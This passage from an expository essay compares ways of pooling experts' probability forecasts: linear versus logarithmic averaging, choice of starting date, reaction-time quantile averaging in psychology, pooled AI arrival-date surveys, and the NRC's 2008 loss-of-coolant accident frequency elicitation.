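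By contrast, the hazard rate of the probability average falls over time, because each year without the event moves weight away from the forecaster with the 10% rate. It starts at 5.5% per year and drops to 3.6% after ten years without the event and 1.1% after fifty. The probability average therefore has nearly the shortest 10% quantile in the table and by far the longest 90% quantile.

If the two forecasters hold rival theories, that behaviour is correct, because years without the event are evidence against the faster theory. The other three pools are steadier over time because they always weight the forecasters equally. *Combining probability distributions* considers ways to set the weights in a logarithmic pool, including one that lets new data change how much each expert counts. When the forecasts are of a single event that has not happened, the only new data are the years without it.

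If one of two forecasters answers "never", averaging their quantiles gives "never" on both the linear and the logarithmic scale. Averaging their probabilities gives at most a 50% chance that the event ever happens. Treating "never" as a hazard rate of zero and averaging the two rates gives half the other forecaster's rate.

AI forecasts rarely have constant hazard rates. For example, Epoch AI's 2023 trend extrapolation implies average hazard rates of about 15% per year from 2025 to 2030, 5% from 2030 to 2050 and 1% from 2050 to 2100. If 2030 passed without the event or any other news, the median of that forecast would move from 2029 to about 2043. The median remaining wait would grow, whereas under a constant rate it would stay the same. Someone pooling several such forecasts on a logarithmic scale would therefore get a different result each year, even if every forecaster updated perfectly.

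### How psychologists average reaction times

Psychologists face the same problem when they measure how long people take to respond to a signal in the laboratory. These times are a fraction of a second, and their distribution is skewed, with a long right tail. Each person often completes too few trials to show the shape of their distribution clearly, so researchers average quantiles across people. They have routinely done this on the linear scale since Ratcliff introduced the practice to the field in 1979.

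Blinch and Cousineau (2024), in *Response time distribution analysis of medium-sized datasets in MATLAB*, argue that linear averaging can create features in the group's distribution that no individual has. They use a method that Cousineau and colleagues published in 2016, which averages on the logarithmic scale but changes the zero first:

1. Estimate each person's base time, the shortest time in which that person could respond correctly.
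2. Find each person's quantiles.
3. Subtract the person's base time from them.
4. Take the geometric mean across people at each probability level.
5. Add back the arithmetic mean of the base times.

The data came from 41 people who held down a button, then pressed whichever of two targets lit up, 10 or 20 centimetres away. In half the trials, spectacles blocked their view once the hand began to move. In one condition, the base time averaged 202 milliseconds, and the group's quantiles ran from 232 to 385 milliseconds. The slowest quantile is 1.7 times the fastest when both are measured from the signal, but 6.1 times the fastest when they are measured from the base time, which reduces them to 182 and 30 milliseconds.

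Reaction time measured from the signal has a valid zero by Stevens's rule, because nobody responds before the signal and 400 milliseconds is twice 200. Cousineau and colleagues still move the zero, because nobody can respond in roughly the first fifth of a second, and counting that time makes people look more alike than they are. Suppose two people have quantiles of 220 and 380 milliseconds and a base time of 200. The logarithmic average is 289 milliseconds if time is counted from the signal, and 260 if it is counted from the base time and the 200 is then added back. The linear average is 300 either way. Taking logarithms requires a ratio scale, but a ratio scale doesn't guarantee a sensible zero.

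The method's weak point is the base time, which nobody observes. Blinch and Cousineau estimate it from the fastest and mean responses. With 64 trials per person, their formula places it below the fastest response by about a fifth of the gap between the fastest and the mean. Sternberg (2023), in *Combining reaction‑time distributions to conserve shape*, left the method out of a comparison of ways to combine distributions on the grounds that the estimate of the minimum depends on an assumption about the shape that researchers are trying to discover.

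Sternberg's comparison is also evidence against averaging quantiles on the linear scale. Sternberg drew samples of 30 to 200 simulated reaction times from known distributions, combined four or ten samples at a time, and measured how much the combined shape differed from the true shape. Quantile averaging did much worse than a method that shifts and stretches every sample to a common position and width and then merges them. Quantile averaging was inadequate even when the true distributions were shifted and stretched copies of one another, the case where theory favours it.

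That failure only partly applies to forecasting. Sternberg's problem arose with small samples, whose quantiles are noisy. A smooth curve reported by a forecaster doesn't have this noise, and when the curves differ only in position and width, the two methods give identical results. This argument is weaker for surveys that collect only three points from each person.

Rouder and Speckman raised a different objection in 2004. They simulated reaction times from three families of skewed distributions and compared quantile averaging with fitting a curve to each person and averaging the fitted parameters. Parameter averaging did better for two of the families. Quantile averaging did better only for the third, the Weibull distribution, and only when each person contributed few observations. Sternberg accepts that parameter averaging sometimes does better, but points out that it makes sense only for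 researchers who know which family the data come from. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* suggests that the apparent advantage of quantile averaging, a group curve that looks like a typical member's, may be largely an illusion.

Parameter averaging still requires a choice of scale, because averaging hazard rates gives a different answer from averaging mean waits. The curve that psychologists most often fit to reaction times has an exponential part described by its mean, so averaging that parameter amounts to averaging waits on the linear scale.

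Researchers have kept using quantile averaging despite these results. *Sequential Effects on Reaction Time Distributions* acknowledges that the method may not preserve the shape of individual distributions but calls it simple and convenient for showing differences between experimental conditions.

Each participant in a reaction-time experiment has their own true distribution, and psychologists want a curve that represents a typical person. AI forecasters are all predicting the same event, so a pool that faithfully represents the typical forecaster may still be a poor forecast. None of the reaction-time studies tests how well a pool forecasts, which is another reason to be cautious in applying their results here.

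One practical check also applies to forecasts. Sternberg reports that Thomas and Ross recommended testing, before averaging, whether people's distributions are shifted and stretched copies of one another. The test is a quantile-quantile plot, which plots one person's quantiles against another's at the same levels. If the points fall on a straight line, the two distributions have the same shape on that scale. Sternberg had seen no evidence of any psychologist doing this before averaging quantiles.

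For dates, an analyst could draw the plot for calendar years and again for the logarithms of waiting times from several starting dates, then see which version is straightest. This check needs many quantiles per forecaster. Any two points lie on a line, so three quantiles leave only one point to test straightness, and the analyst could choose a starting date that makes that point fit.

### Arguments for particular starting dates

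**The day of the forecast** is the most obvious starting date. Transformative AI has not arrived, so every forecaster agrees that the wait from that day is more than zero, and this is the latest starting date for which that is certain. Surveys that ask how many years from now something will happen already use it. Of the starting dates considered here, it is also the only one that keeps constant-hazard forecasts consistent from year to year.

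Averaging the logarithms of waiting times makes the result very sensitive to short waits. If the early forecaster in the example moves from 2030 to 2027, the pooled median falls from 2046 to 2036. If the late forecaster instead moves three years earlier, from 2126 to 2123, the pooled median moves by about four months. This is reasonable if forecasters are as likely to be wrong by a factor of two about a 4-year wait as about a 100-year wait. It fits poorly when the early forecaster's date depends on, say, the completion of a particular data centre, because uncertainty about a building schedule doesn't shrink to nothing as the forecast date approaches.

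**A fixed recent date**, such as the day of the first survey in a series, removes the drift. With 2026 as a permanent starting date, the pooled median stays at 2046 for as long as the forecasters keep their dates. This suits anyone who wants to compare pools over time, because any change must come from the forecasters. But the date loses its justification as the years pass, since by 2040 nobody's uncertainty would grow in proportion to the time since 2026.

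The argument for **1956** is different and depends on when people began trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates when AGI might arrive using almost nothing except how long people have tried to build it. The method treats each period of effort as a trial that can succeed or fail. Its four inputs are the chance of success on the first trial, a number of "virtual successes" that controls how fast failures lower that chance, a definition of a trial, and a start time. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains that serious attempts to build AGI began around 1956, the year of the Dartmouth Conference, so its absence in earlier years is not very informative. Counting each calendar year as a trial, there had been 65 failures by 2021.

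The simplest rule of this kind, Laplace's rule, gives the next trial a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure together gives the probability that the next k trials also fail:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 1 + k)

After 70 years without success, the median remaining wait is 71 years, about as long as the time already spent. The probability depends only on the ratio of total time to elapsed time. A forecast made this way is naturally logarithmic in the years since 1956, which is the best argument for taking that year as zero.

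However, the argument also depends on the other inputs. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year, which is implausibly high for 1956. With an illustrative first-trial chance of 1 in 100 and one virtual success, the chance after n failures is 1/(100 + n). That matches Laplace's rule with 98 extra failures, as if the effort had begun in 1858. So the starting date that makes this forecast logarithmic is earlier than the date research began. Davidson also considers trials other than calendar years, and under those definitions elapsed time should not be measured in years.

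The start time in these models also determines how much evidence one forecaster draws from the years without AGI, whereas in pooling it is the zero from which every forecaster's wait is measured. Using 1956 as that zero adds 70 years to everyone's wait, including forecasters who reason from compute trends and give 1956 no role. In the example, this reduces the late forecaster's wait from 25 times the early forecaster's to 2.3 times, which brings the logarithmic average within ten years of the linear one. Starting in 1858 instead gives a logarithmic average of 2073. For these two forecasters, the choice among distant starting dates matters much less than the choice between a distant date and the present.

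The closest equivalent of the psychologists' base time is each forecaster's earliest possible date. An analyst could ask every forecaster for the date before which arrival is impossible, average the years from that date to the forecaster's median on the logarithmic scale, and add the result to the arithmetic mean of the earliest dates. Suppose the early forecaster rules out anything before 2028 and the late forecaster anything before 2046. Their medians are 2 and 80 years after those dates, and the geometric mean of 2 and 80 is 12.6 years. The average of the earliest dates is 2037, so the pooled median is about 2050.

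This procedure doesn't depend on the calendar's zero or need a common starting date, because moving the zero shifts the earliest dates and the forecasts equally. But it relies on each forecaster's earliest date, the point of a distribution that people know least about. If the late forecaster doesn't rule out arrival this year, that forecaster's earliest date becomes 2026, the excess becomes 100 years, and the pooled median falls to about 2041. If neither forecaster rules it out, the procedure is the same as counting from the day of the forecast.

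Averaging dates on the linear scale requires no starting date, which is its main advantage for calendar years, but one very late date can dominate the result. If one forecaster's median is 2030 and another's is 2126, the linear average is 2078 and the logarithmic average, counted from 2026, is 2046. If the later median moved to 3026, the linear average would rise to 2528 and the logarithmic average to 2089. A reader could then learn little from the linear average about what either forecaster expects this century.

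## How forecasts of AI arrival dates have been pooled

Analysts who publish pooled arrival dates for advanced AI seldom average the years on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. An analyst has reworked the public raw answers to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, and the results show what goes wrong when the years are averaged.

### The survey and its published dates

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the survey among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *FAQ* lists four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 wave, which Grace and colleagues describe, AI Impacts used two questions about human-level AI. It asked 1,714 people about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 people about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines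 could do the same for every occupation. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

Half of the respondents gave waiting times and half gave probabilities for fixed dates, as with the survey's other milestones. The latest fixed date was 40 years away for tasks and 50 years away for occupations.

Before pooling the answers, the analysts subtracted 2023 from those between 2000 and 3000, because some people had typed a calendar year instead of a waiting time. They recorded "never" and "infinity" as 100,000,000 years. After fitting the gamma curves, they averaged the probabilities in each year. For tasks, the pooled curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. For occupations, it reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116.

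Grace and colleagues found that the number of years they used to represent "never" made no difference to their results. They averaged probabilities, so a curve that stays at zero for the next few centuries adds zero to the average over that period, whether "never" means a hundred million years or a billion.

### The raw answers in years

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the answers before any curve fitting. These are the waiting times from the respondents who were given the probabilities:

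| Question | Probability | 15% answered at or below | Median answer | 85% answered at or below | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 | 508,000 |
| Occupations | 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 | 784,000 |
| Occupations | 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 | 1,010,000 |
| Tasks | 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| Tasks | 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| Tasks | 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |

For a 50% chance of full automation of labour, the median answer is 70 years and the mean is about 784,000. Three answers of "never" among about 380, each recorded as 100,000,000 years, would produce a mean of that size. If the analysts had recorded "never" as a billion years, the same answers would have given a mean of nearly 8 million.

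Linear quantile averaging takes this mean at each probability level. For these respondents, it would put the pooled median for occupations around the year 786,000. It would also give less than a 10% chance of full automation within half a million years, although 85% of respondents put the 10% point at 100 years or less. Removing the "never" answers would not solve this. The 50% answers on tasks have a median of 20 years and a mean of 1,310. That mean is too low to include even one recorded "never", so a few very large finite answers must have raised it. Adamczewski explains that waiting times have a lower limit but no upper one, so extremely large values inevitably dominate their arithmetic mean.

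The geometric mean of years gives such answers much less influence, but Adamczewski judged that it has numerical and conceptual problems like those of the geometric mean of odds. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. A single 0% or 100% then determines the pooled result, and if both occur, the result is undefined. Rounding also favours the confident optimists, since a computer can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ up to 1. More precise arithmetic would not solve this, because many respondents typed 0% or 100% themselves.

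For forecasts in years, waits of zero and answers of "never" cause the corresponding problem, but replacing "never" with a finite number of years makes the numerical problem fairly mild. If three of 380 answers are recorded as 100 million years and the rest are around 70, the geometric mean rises by about 12%. Recording those three as a billion years would raise it by about 14%.

A more serious conceptual problem comes from the respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates. At least 15% of those asked about occupations gave a 0% chance within 50 years. That answer is equally consistent with a median of 80 years and one of 80,000, so the median has to come from the fitted curve. Averaging quantiles on any scale would treat that median as the respondent's opinion. Averaging probabilities is also affected, but only for dates more than 50 years away, which include the published median of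 2116.

### The median and its effect

That left the mean of the probabilities, used in the survey, and the median. Adamczewski chose the median because taking it over probabilities or over years gives the same curve. He suspected this was a theorem but had not proved it. He rated his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low" and called the mean of probabilities a reasonable option.

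The mean and the median differ most where opinion is split. For 2080 and 2100, the respondents asked about occupations form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The mean falls between them, at a probability few respondents gave. The median stays with the cluster that has more than half the respondents, and it moves quickly to the other when the majority changes at later dates. This makes the median curve steep, but the steepness doesn't mean that the respondents are confident. By 2500, a majority are nearly certain that full automation will be feasible, but a sizeable minority give probabilities low enough to keep the mean well below 100%.

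Adamczewski also merged the two questions, giving them equal weight, and replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through each person's three points. The table compares the result with the published curves. Its third row is a rough estimate of the effect of merging the questions under the original rule, made by drawing straight lines between the published points.

| Pool | 20% | 50% | 80% |
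|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, probability averaging (published) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, probability averaging (published) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, probability averaging (rough estimate) | 2037 | 2080 | after 2110 |
| Both merged, median (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The table uses Adamczewski's figure of 2110 for the occupations median, where Grace and colleagues report 2116.)

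Nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from merging the questions. Adamczewski notes that when the questions are kept separate, his method gives median years very similar to the published ones. In his plots, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, and the two are close near the 50% level.

The choice of pooling rule has little effect on the median year but a larger effect on the 20% and 80% dates. Under the rough estimate, switching from the mean to the median delays the 20% date by about 11 years. It also brings the 80% date forward to 2103 from some time after 2110, possibly centuries after.

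The pooled curves barely moved when Adamczewski replaced the gamma fits. Most of the original fits were acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. The original fitting method minimised squared differences between probabilities, so a gap of five percentage points near 99% counted no more than the same gap near 50%.

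Merging the questions is debatable. Automating every task seems to imply automating every occupation, so the two dates ought to be close, and the gap of about 70 years looks like an effect of wording. Publishing both dates also lets people choose between them, and six of the seven papers that Adamczewski found citing either result gave only the date for tasks. But the questions differ in other ways. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question followed several others about particular jobs. Adamczewski had "moderate" confidence in the merger.

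The form of the question also has a large effect. For tasks, the pooled median wait was 34 years among respondents given dates and 17 years among those given probabilities. Grace and colleagues weighted the two groups equally and do not know which is more accurate.

AI Impacts has since released results from the 2024 wave. Its page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes them as "sooner than we thought". AI Impacts had planned to use Adamczewski's code for later waves, and that code has a setting for the pooling rule. Anyone comparing the 2024 dates with 2047 should check that both come from the same pooling rule and the same question.

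### Other published pools

An earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), also fitted gamma distributions, and reported the median answer, the mean answer and the pooled forecast side by side. Across its five scenarios, the median wait in the pooled forecast ranged from about 12 to 56 years. Reporting all three lets readers see when a few large answers have raised the mean above the median.

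The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked forecasters for the years by which they saw a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of an "advanced AI" system. Four tests defined such a system, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the median year at each probability. The 32 to 34 superforecasters gave 2035, 2060 and 2120, and the 23 or 24 experts gave 2029, 2046 and 2097. Using medians avoids the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale, but each figure may depend on very few people. Nine of the experts specialised in AI, and their median year for a 50% chance, also 2046, is the fifth-earliest of their nine answers.

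These figures also give some evidence about which scale forecasters have in mind. Counted from 2022, the superforecasters' waits are 13, 38 and 98 years. The ratios between successive waits are 2.9 and 2.6, so the waits are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as are the experts' waits of 7, 24 and 75 years. But in the AI Impacts survey, the median answers on occupations were 40, 70 and 100 years, which are evenly spaced on a linear scale. Neither scale fits all three sets of answers, so their spacing alone does not show which one to use.

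Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions, pools probabilities for chosen dates. In a set of AI forecasts from 2022, it dropped the highest and lowest of 11 answers and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. This gave an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100, from answers between 45% and 99.5%. Including the two dropped answers would raise the result to about 84%. Dropping the highest and lowest answers protects the pool against a stray 0% or 100%, but only if there is no more than one at each end, and the AI Impacts survey has far more. Adamczewski replaced extreme answers with milder ones and found that the result depended heavily on the cut-off. The geometric mean of odds came close to the average of probabilities only when he raised every probability below about 10% to 10% and lowered every one above about 90% to 90%.

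Samotsvety's answers cover only a few dates, so finding a median year requires fitting a curve to them. In January 2023, the group's pooled chances of artificial general intelligence (AGI) were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. A researcher updating Epoch AI's literature review of timelines fitted a gamma distribution to each member's forecast and pooled the curves using the geometric mean of odds. This gave 28%, 59% and 89%, with a median of 2043, the year that Grace and colleagues quote for the group. The increase for 2100 probably comes from the gamma curve, which has to climb to 100% and so cannot represent a forecaster who thinks AGI may never arrive. The gamma curve also measures waiting time from a starting date, so this pool needs such a date even though the geometric mean of odds does not.

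The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters every month. In April and May 2026, it asked for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year if that happens. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an expert median of 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, and a superforecaster median of 2047. The Institute's earlier report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025), has an appendix on estimating pooled distributions, but the 2026 announcement does not state whether the three expert dates come from such a distribution or are medians of the experts' separate answers. If they come from a pooled distribution, they depend on the pooling rule, and perhaps on the choice of scale.

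| Pool | Event | Rule | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | All tasks | Gamma curves, probability averaging | 2047 |
| Adamczewski | All tasks or occupations | Exact curves, median | 2073 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Four tests | Median at each probability level | 2060 |
| Samotsvety, recalculated | Strong Turing test | Gamma curves, geometric mean of odds | 2043 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Panel majority agrees AGI exists | Not stated in the announcement | 2050, if before 2100 |

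None of the four stated rules averages years, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale, which changes the result by a factor of 500 in the invented compute example, therefore has little direct effect on these headline dates. It affects them indirectly, through the curves fitted to each person's answers.

### Reading a headline median year

How the event is defined often matters more than the pooling rule. The tournament's superforecasters put the arrival of "advanced AI" at 2060. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of only 13% to AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as AI that can fully substitute for human labour or changes the world as much as that would. A few members of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, now say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5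 Timelines Update*). They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. That date can't be compared directly with the 2050 forecast for AI that beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation.

A headline may also leave out a condition. The forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that a majority of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Linear interpolation between the panel's 50% and 75% dates puts the unconditional median around 2058. Both figures are approximate, because the median date and the median probability may come from different experts.

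"Median year" can mean the middle value of the forecasters' own 50% dates or the year in which a pooled curve reaches 50%. The two agree when the pool is the median curve, but they can differ when the pool averages probabilities. The reader therefore needs to know which rule produced the curve, how answers of "never" were treated, and what curve was used to fill the gaps between the answers.

It also helps to look at more than one point on the pooled curve and at the spread of individual opinion. Adamczewski recommends against reducing the survey to a single median year. He summarizes the experts as thinking that full automation of tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

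## Averaging frequencies in a reactor safety study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published one panel's estimates of how often pipes break in nuclear power plants, pooled on both a linear and a logarithmic scale. Its report, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829, 2008), gives both sets of results and the reasons for the choice of scale, and reviewers argued about that choice for years.

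In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or another part of the cooling system breaks and the reactor loses the water that cools its fuel. NRC rules required every plant to cope with a sudden, complete break of its largest pipe. The NRC's staff thought such a break extremely unlikely and wanted to base the rules on a smaller one, so they needed to know how often breaks of each size occur. They could not learn this from the record, because only small breaks had occurred at American plants.

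### The panel and its answers

The NRC recruited twelve specialists from reactor and utility companies, engineering consultancies, research laboratories, and safety bodies in Sweden and Germany. It asked them about six break sizes in boiling-water and pressurised-water reactors. Some panelists answered for only one type of reactor.

Few people can judge a frequency of one in a million directly, so each panelist compared the parts of a plant with reference cases and answered in ratios. Each answer had a middle value with a 50% chance of being too low, a lower bound with a 5% chance of being too high, and an upper bound with a 5% chance of being too low. The NRC analysts treated these as the median and the 5% and 95% quantiles of a lognormal distribution, allowing different widths above and below the median because many answers were lopsided. They then added up the parts to get each panelist's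 distribution for the total frequency of breaks, and described it by its mean and the same three quantiles.

The panelists largely agreed about what causes breaks, but their frequency estimates often differed by several orders of magnitude. The spread was widest for large breaks, which are the least like anything that has happened.

### The case for the geometric mean

The analysts pooled each of the four numbers separately, taking the geometric mean of the panelists' medians, of their means, and so on. For the quantiles, this is quantile averaging on the logarithmic scale.

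Their main argument starts from an assumption that the panelists share no bias. They wrote each panelist's estimate as

U = g × e^W

where g is the true value and W is an error from a bell curve centred on zero. Taking logarithms gives ln U = ln g + W. The errors tend to cancel when one averages the logarithms, so the geometric mean of the estimates is the natural estimate of g.

This assumption presupposes a logarithmic scale, because it makes a panelist as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If it holds, the arithmetic mean is too high on average by a factor of e^(τ²/2), where τ is the standard deviation of W. That factor is 14 for errors of about one order of magnitude. If the panelists' errors instead cancel in plain frequencies, the arithmetic mean is right on average and the geometric mean is too low. "No shared bias" is therefore a reason to use the geometric mean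 only if one already thinks of errors as factors.

The analysts had some evidence that central estimates work. In a training session, the panelists answered questions about chronic disease statistics, and the group's estimates were more accurate than the individuals'. But errors about disease statistics may not resemble errors about pipes that have never broken.

The analysts also wanted a group estimate near the middle of the panel's opinions, and when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, one or two high answers determine the arithmetic mean. They cited a textbook by von Winterfeldt and Edwards, who recommend averaging probabilities in general but averaging the logarithms of the odds when probabilities are very low, which is almost the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities.

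The geometric mean was usually within a factor of two of the panel's median. The exception was the largest break in boiling-water reactors, for which two panelists gave means about a hundred times lower than the rest. These two estimates pulled the geometric mean down to about a fifth of the median.

### Results on the two scales

The table compares three ways of pooling the same answers for boiling-water reactors. The frequencies are in breaks per reactor per year and include a small adjustment for overconfidence.

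| Break size | Pool | 5% quantile | Median | Mean | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch or more | Geometric mean | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |
| ½ inch or more | Arithmetic mean | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 5.4 × 10⁻³ |
| ½ inch or more | Probability average | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 5.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 7 inches or more | Geometric mean | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
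| 7 inches or more | Arithmetic mean | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 7 inches or more | Probability average | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The pooled means differ by a factor of about two for the small break and 36 for the large break, or one large break in 137,000 reactor-years against one in 3,800. In both cases the probability average and the geometric mean have nearly the same median, so they differ mostly in the upper tail.

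One person, Panelist C, accounts for most of the gap at 7 inches. C worried about corrosion cracks in the large pipes that recirculate water and expected a failure there to lead directly to a larger break. C's estimated frequency for breaks of this size was about a hundred times higher than the others'. Across all six break sizes and both types of reactor, the arithmetic mean of the panelists' means was between 1.5 and 41 times the geometric mean, before the overconfidence adjustment. The gap was largest where one or two panelists' estimates were far above the rest.

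The NRC analysts also varied their other assumptions and concluded that the pooling method mattered most. The overconfidence adjustment they adopted raised the pooled means by at most a factor of two. They rejected harsher versions that widened every panelist's bounds, because these could raise the means much more, to frequencies the operating record did not support. Pooling pipes and other components separately before adding them usually changed the results by less than a factor of two.

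A 36-fold difference could change which pipe breaks a rule covers. Suppose a regulator required full protection only against breaks with a mean frequency above one in 100,000 per year, a cutoff chosen here for illustration. Of the break sizes the panel considered, the smallest with a frequency below the cutoff would be 7 inches with the geometric mean and 18 inches with the arithmetic mean.

The operating record gives some support to the geometric mean. Small breaks in boiling-water reactors had occurred at a rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, close to the geometric mean of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ and well below the arithmetic mean of 1.4 × 10⁻³. But many panelists had started from that same record, so it is not an independent check. It also provides little evidence about large breaks, because a thousand reactor-years without a 7-inch break would have a probability of 99% at the geometric mean frequency for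 such breaks and 77% at the arithmetic mean.

### Reviews, replies and the 2024 update

In *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, Alan Brothers of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2005) argued that no pooling rule suits every situation but called the geometric mean a reasonable compromise that reflects the majority while still giving the outliers some influence. Brothers was less sure about the overconfidence adjustment, since experts who do badly on almanac questions may still judge their own field well.

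The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was more critical. It pointed out in 2005 that the geometric mean gave a less cautious result than the probability average, which the NRC had used in earlier risk studies. The committee wrote that decision makers would ideally have a probability distribution that reflected the current state of knowledge, but acknowledged that experts had not agreed on a method for producing one.

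The NRC's staff said at a public workshop in November 2005 that the pooling method had drawn more comments than anything else in the draft (Greene, 2005, *Public Workshop on "Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process"*). They had chosen the geometric mean so that a single panelist with an extremely high or low value would not dominate the result. The committee had also criticised them for not recommending which numbers to use, and they replied that they could not do so without knowing the details of each application.

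The argument continued two years later at a meeting of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee* (2007). Robert Tregoning, one of the study's three authors, said that the aim was a best estimate, that the middle of the group's opinion represented this best, and that the geometric mean was close to the middle. George Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, called this "really a tautology". The objection is fair, because closeness to the panel's median shows that the geometric mean is central, not that it is accurate or the right number for a safety decision.

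In December 2007 the committee advised the NRC to publish the study, to base decisions on all the sensitivity results instead of on one pooling method, and to write consistent guidelines for such exercises. The final version presents the geometric means as its summary but does not recommend one set of numbers for every use. The NRC analysts acknowledged that this puts an extra burden on users, but thought users were in the best position to judge. Their decision makes sense because the pooling methods answer different questions, but it would have helped more to also explain which question each one answers.

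An update has since built the geometric mean into newer numbers. Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025), in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, wanted to bring the frequencies up to date with what engineers knew in 2024. They did so in four steps:

1. Take the geometric mean of the panelists' results for each pipe system as the target frequency.
2. Divide its median by the median rate of cracks and leaks before 2005, which gives the chance that such a defect leads to a break.
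3. Revise the rate of cracks and leaks using the record from 2005 to 2024.
4. Combine the revised rate with the chance from step 2.

The new frequencies for breaks of about 7 inches and larger are at most a tenth of the 2008 ones, which Sallaberry and colleagues attribute to better materials, inspections and water chemistry. The update can't show which pooled estimate was right in 2008, because it started from the geometric mean. Fewer cracks are evidence about how often defects appear, but much of Panelist C's disagreement was about what happens after a pipe fails.

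### The expected-value argument

The strongest case for averaging on the linear scale depends on what the frequency will be used for. The density of the probability average is the average of the experts' densities, so multiplying by the frequency and integrating shows that its mean is the arithmetic mean of the experts' means. The probability average and the arithmetic mean therefore have the same mean in the table.

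For rare events, the mean frequency is also the chance of an accident in the coming year. Suppose a plant owner consults two experts and thinks each is equally likely to be right. One expects a break once in 1,000 years and the other once in 100,000. If a break would cost $10 billion, the expected cost is $10 million a year by the first estimate and $100,000 a year by the second. The owner's expected cost is the average, $5.05 million a year. The geometric mean of the frequencies is once in 10,000 years, which would put the cost at $1 million a year.

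Suppose a safeguard that prevents every break costs $2 million a year. Buying it saves $8 million a year if the alarmed expert is right and wastes $1.9 million if the relaxed expert is, an average gain of about $3 million. An owner who used the geometric mean would refuse it. For someone minimising expected harm, the geometric mean understates the danger, and the correct calculation is to average the frequencies themselves.

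The argument holds only when harm is proportional to frequency. Over 2,000 reactor-years, the experts expect 2 breaks and 0.02 breaks, so the average of 1.01 is still the right expected number. But the chance of at least one break is 86% according to the alarmed expert and 2% according to the relaxed one, which average to 44%. Calculating this chance from the average frequency instead gives 64%, which is too high because it treats the average as a known rate, when the rate is equally likely to be the high one or the low one. Probability averaging gives the right answer to both questions if one keeps the whole distribution and does not reduce it to its mean too early.

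### Replies to the expected-value argument

One reply is that the result depends heavily on the most extreme expert. The arithmetic mean of nine estimates can never be less than a ninth of the highest, however low the other eight are. If the expert who gave the highest estimate misunderstood the question, the pooled mean is wrong by almost as large a factor as that estimate. Brothers adds that the usual justification assumes equally relevant expertise, which a panel chosen for its variety may not have. He also points out that people distrust group discussions in which one or two voices sway everyone, and sees no reason to accept the same imbalance in a formula.

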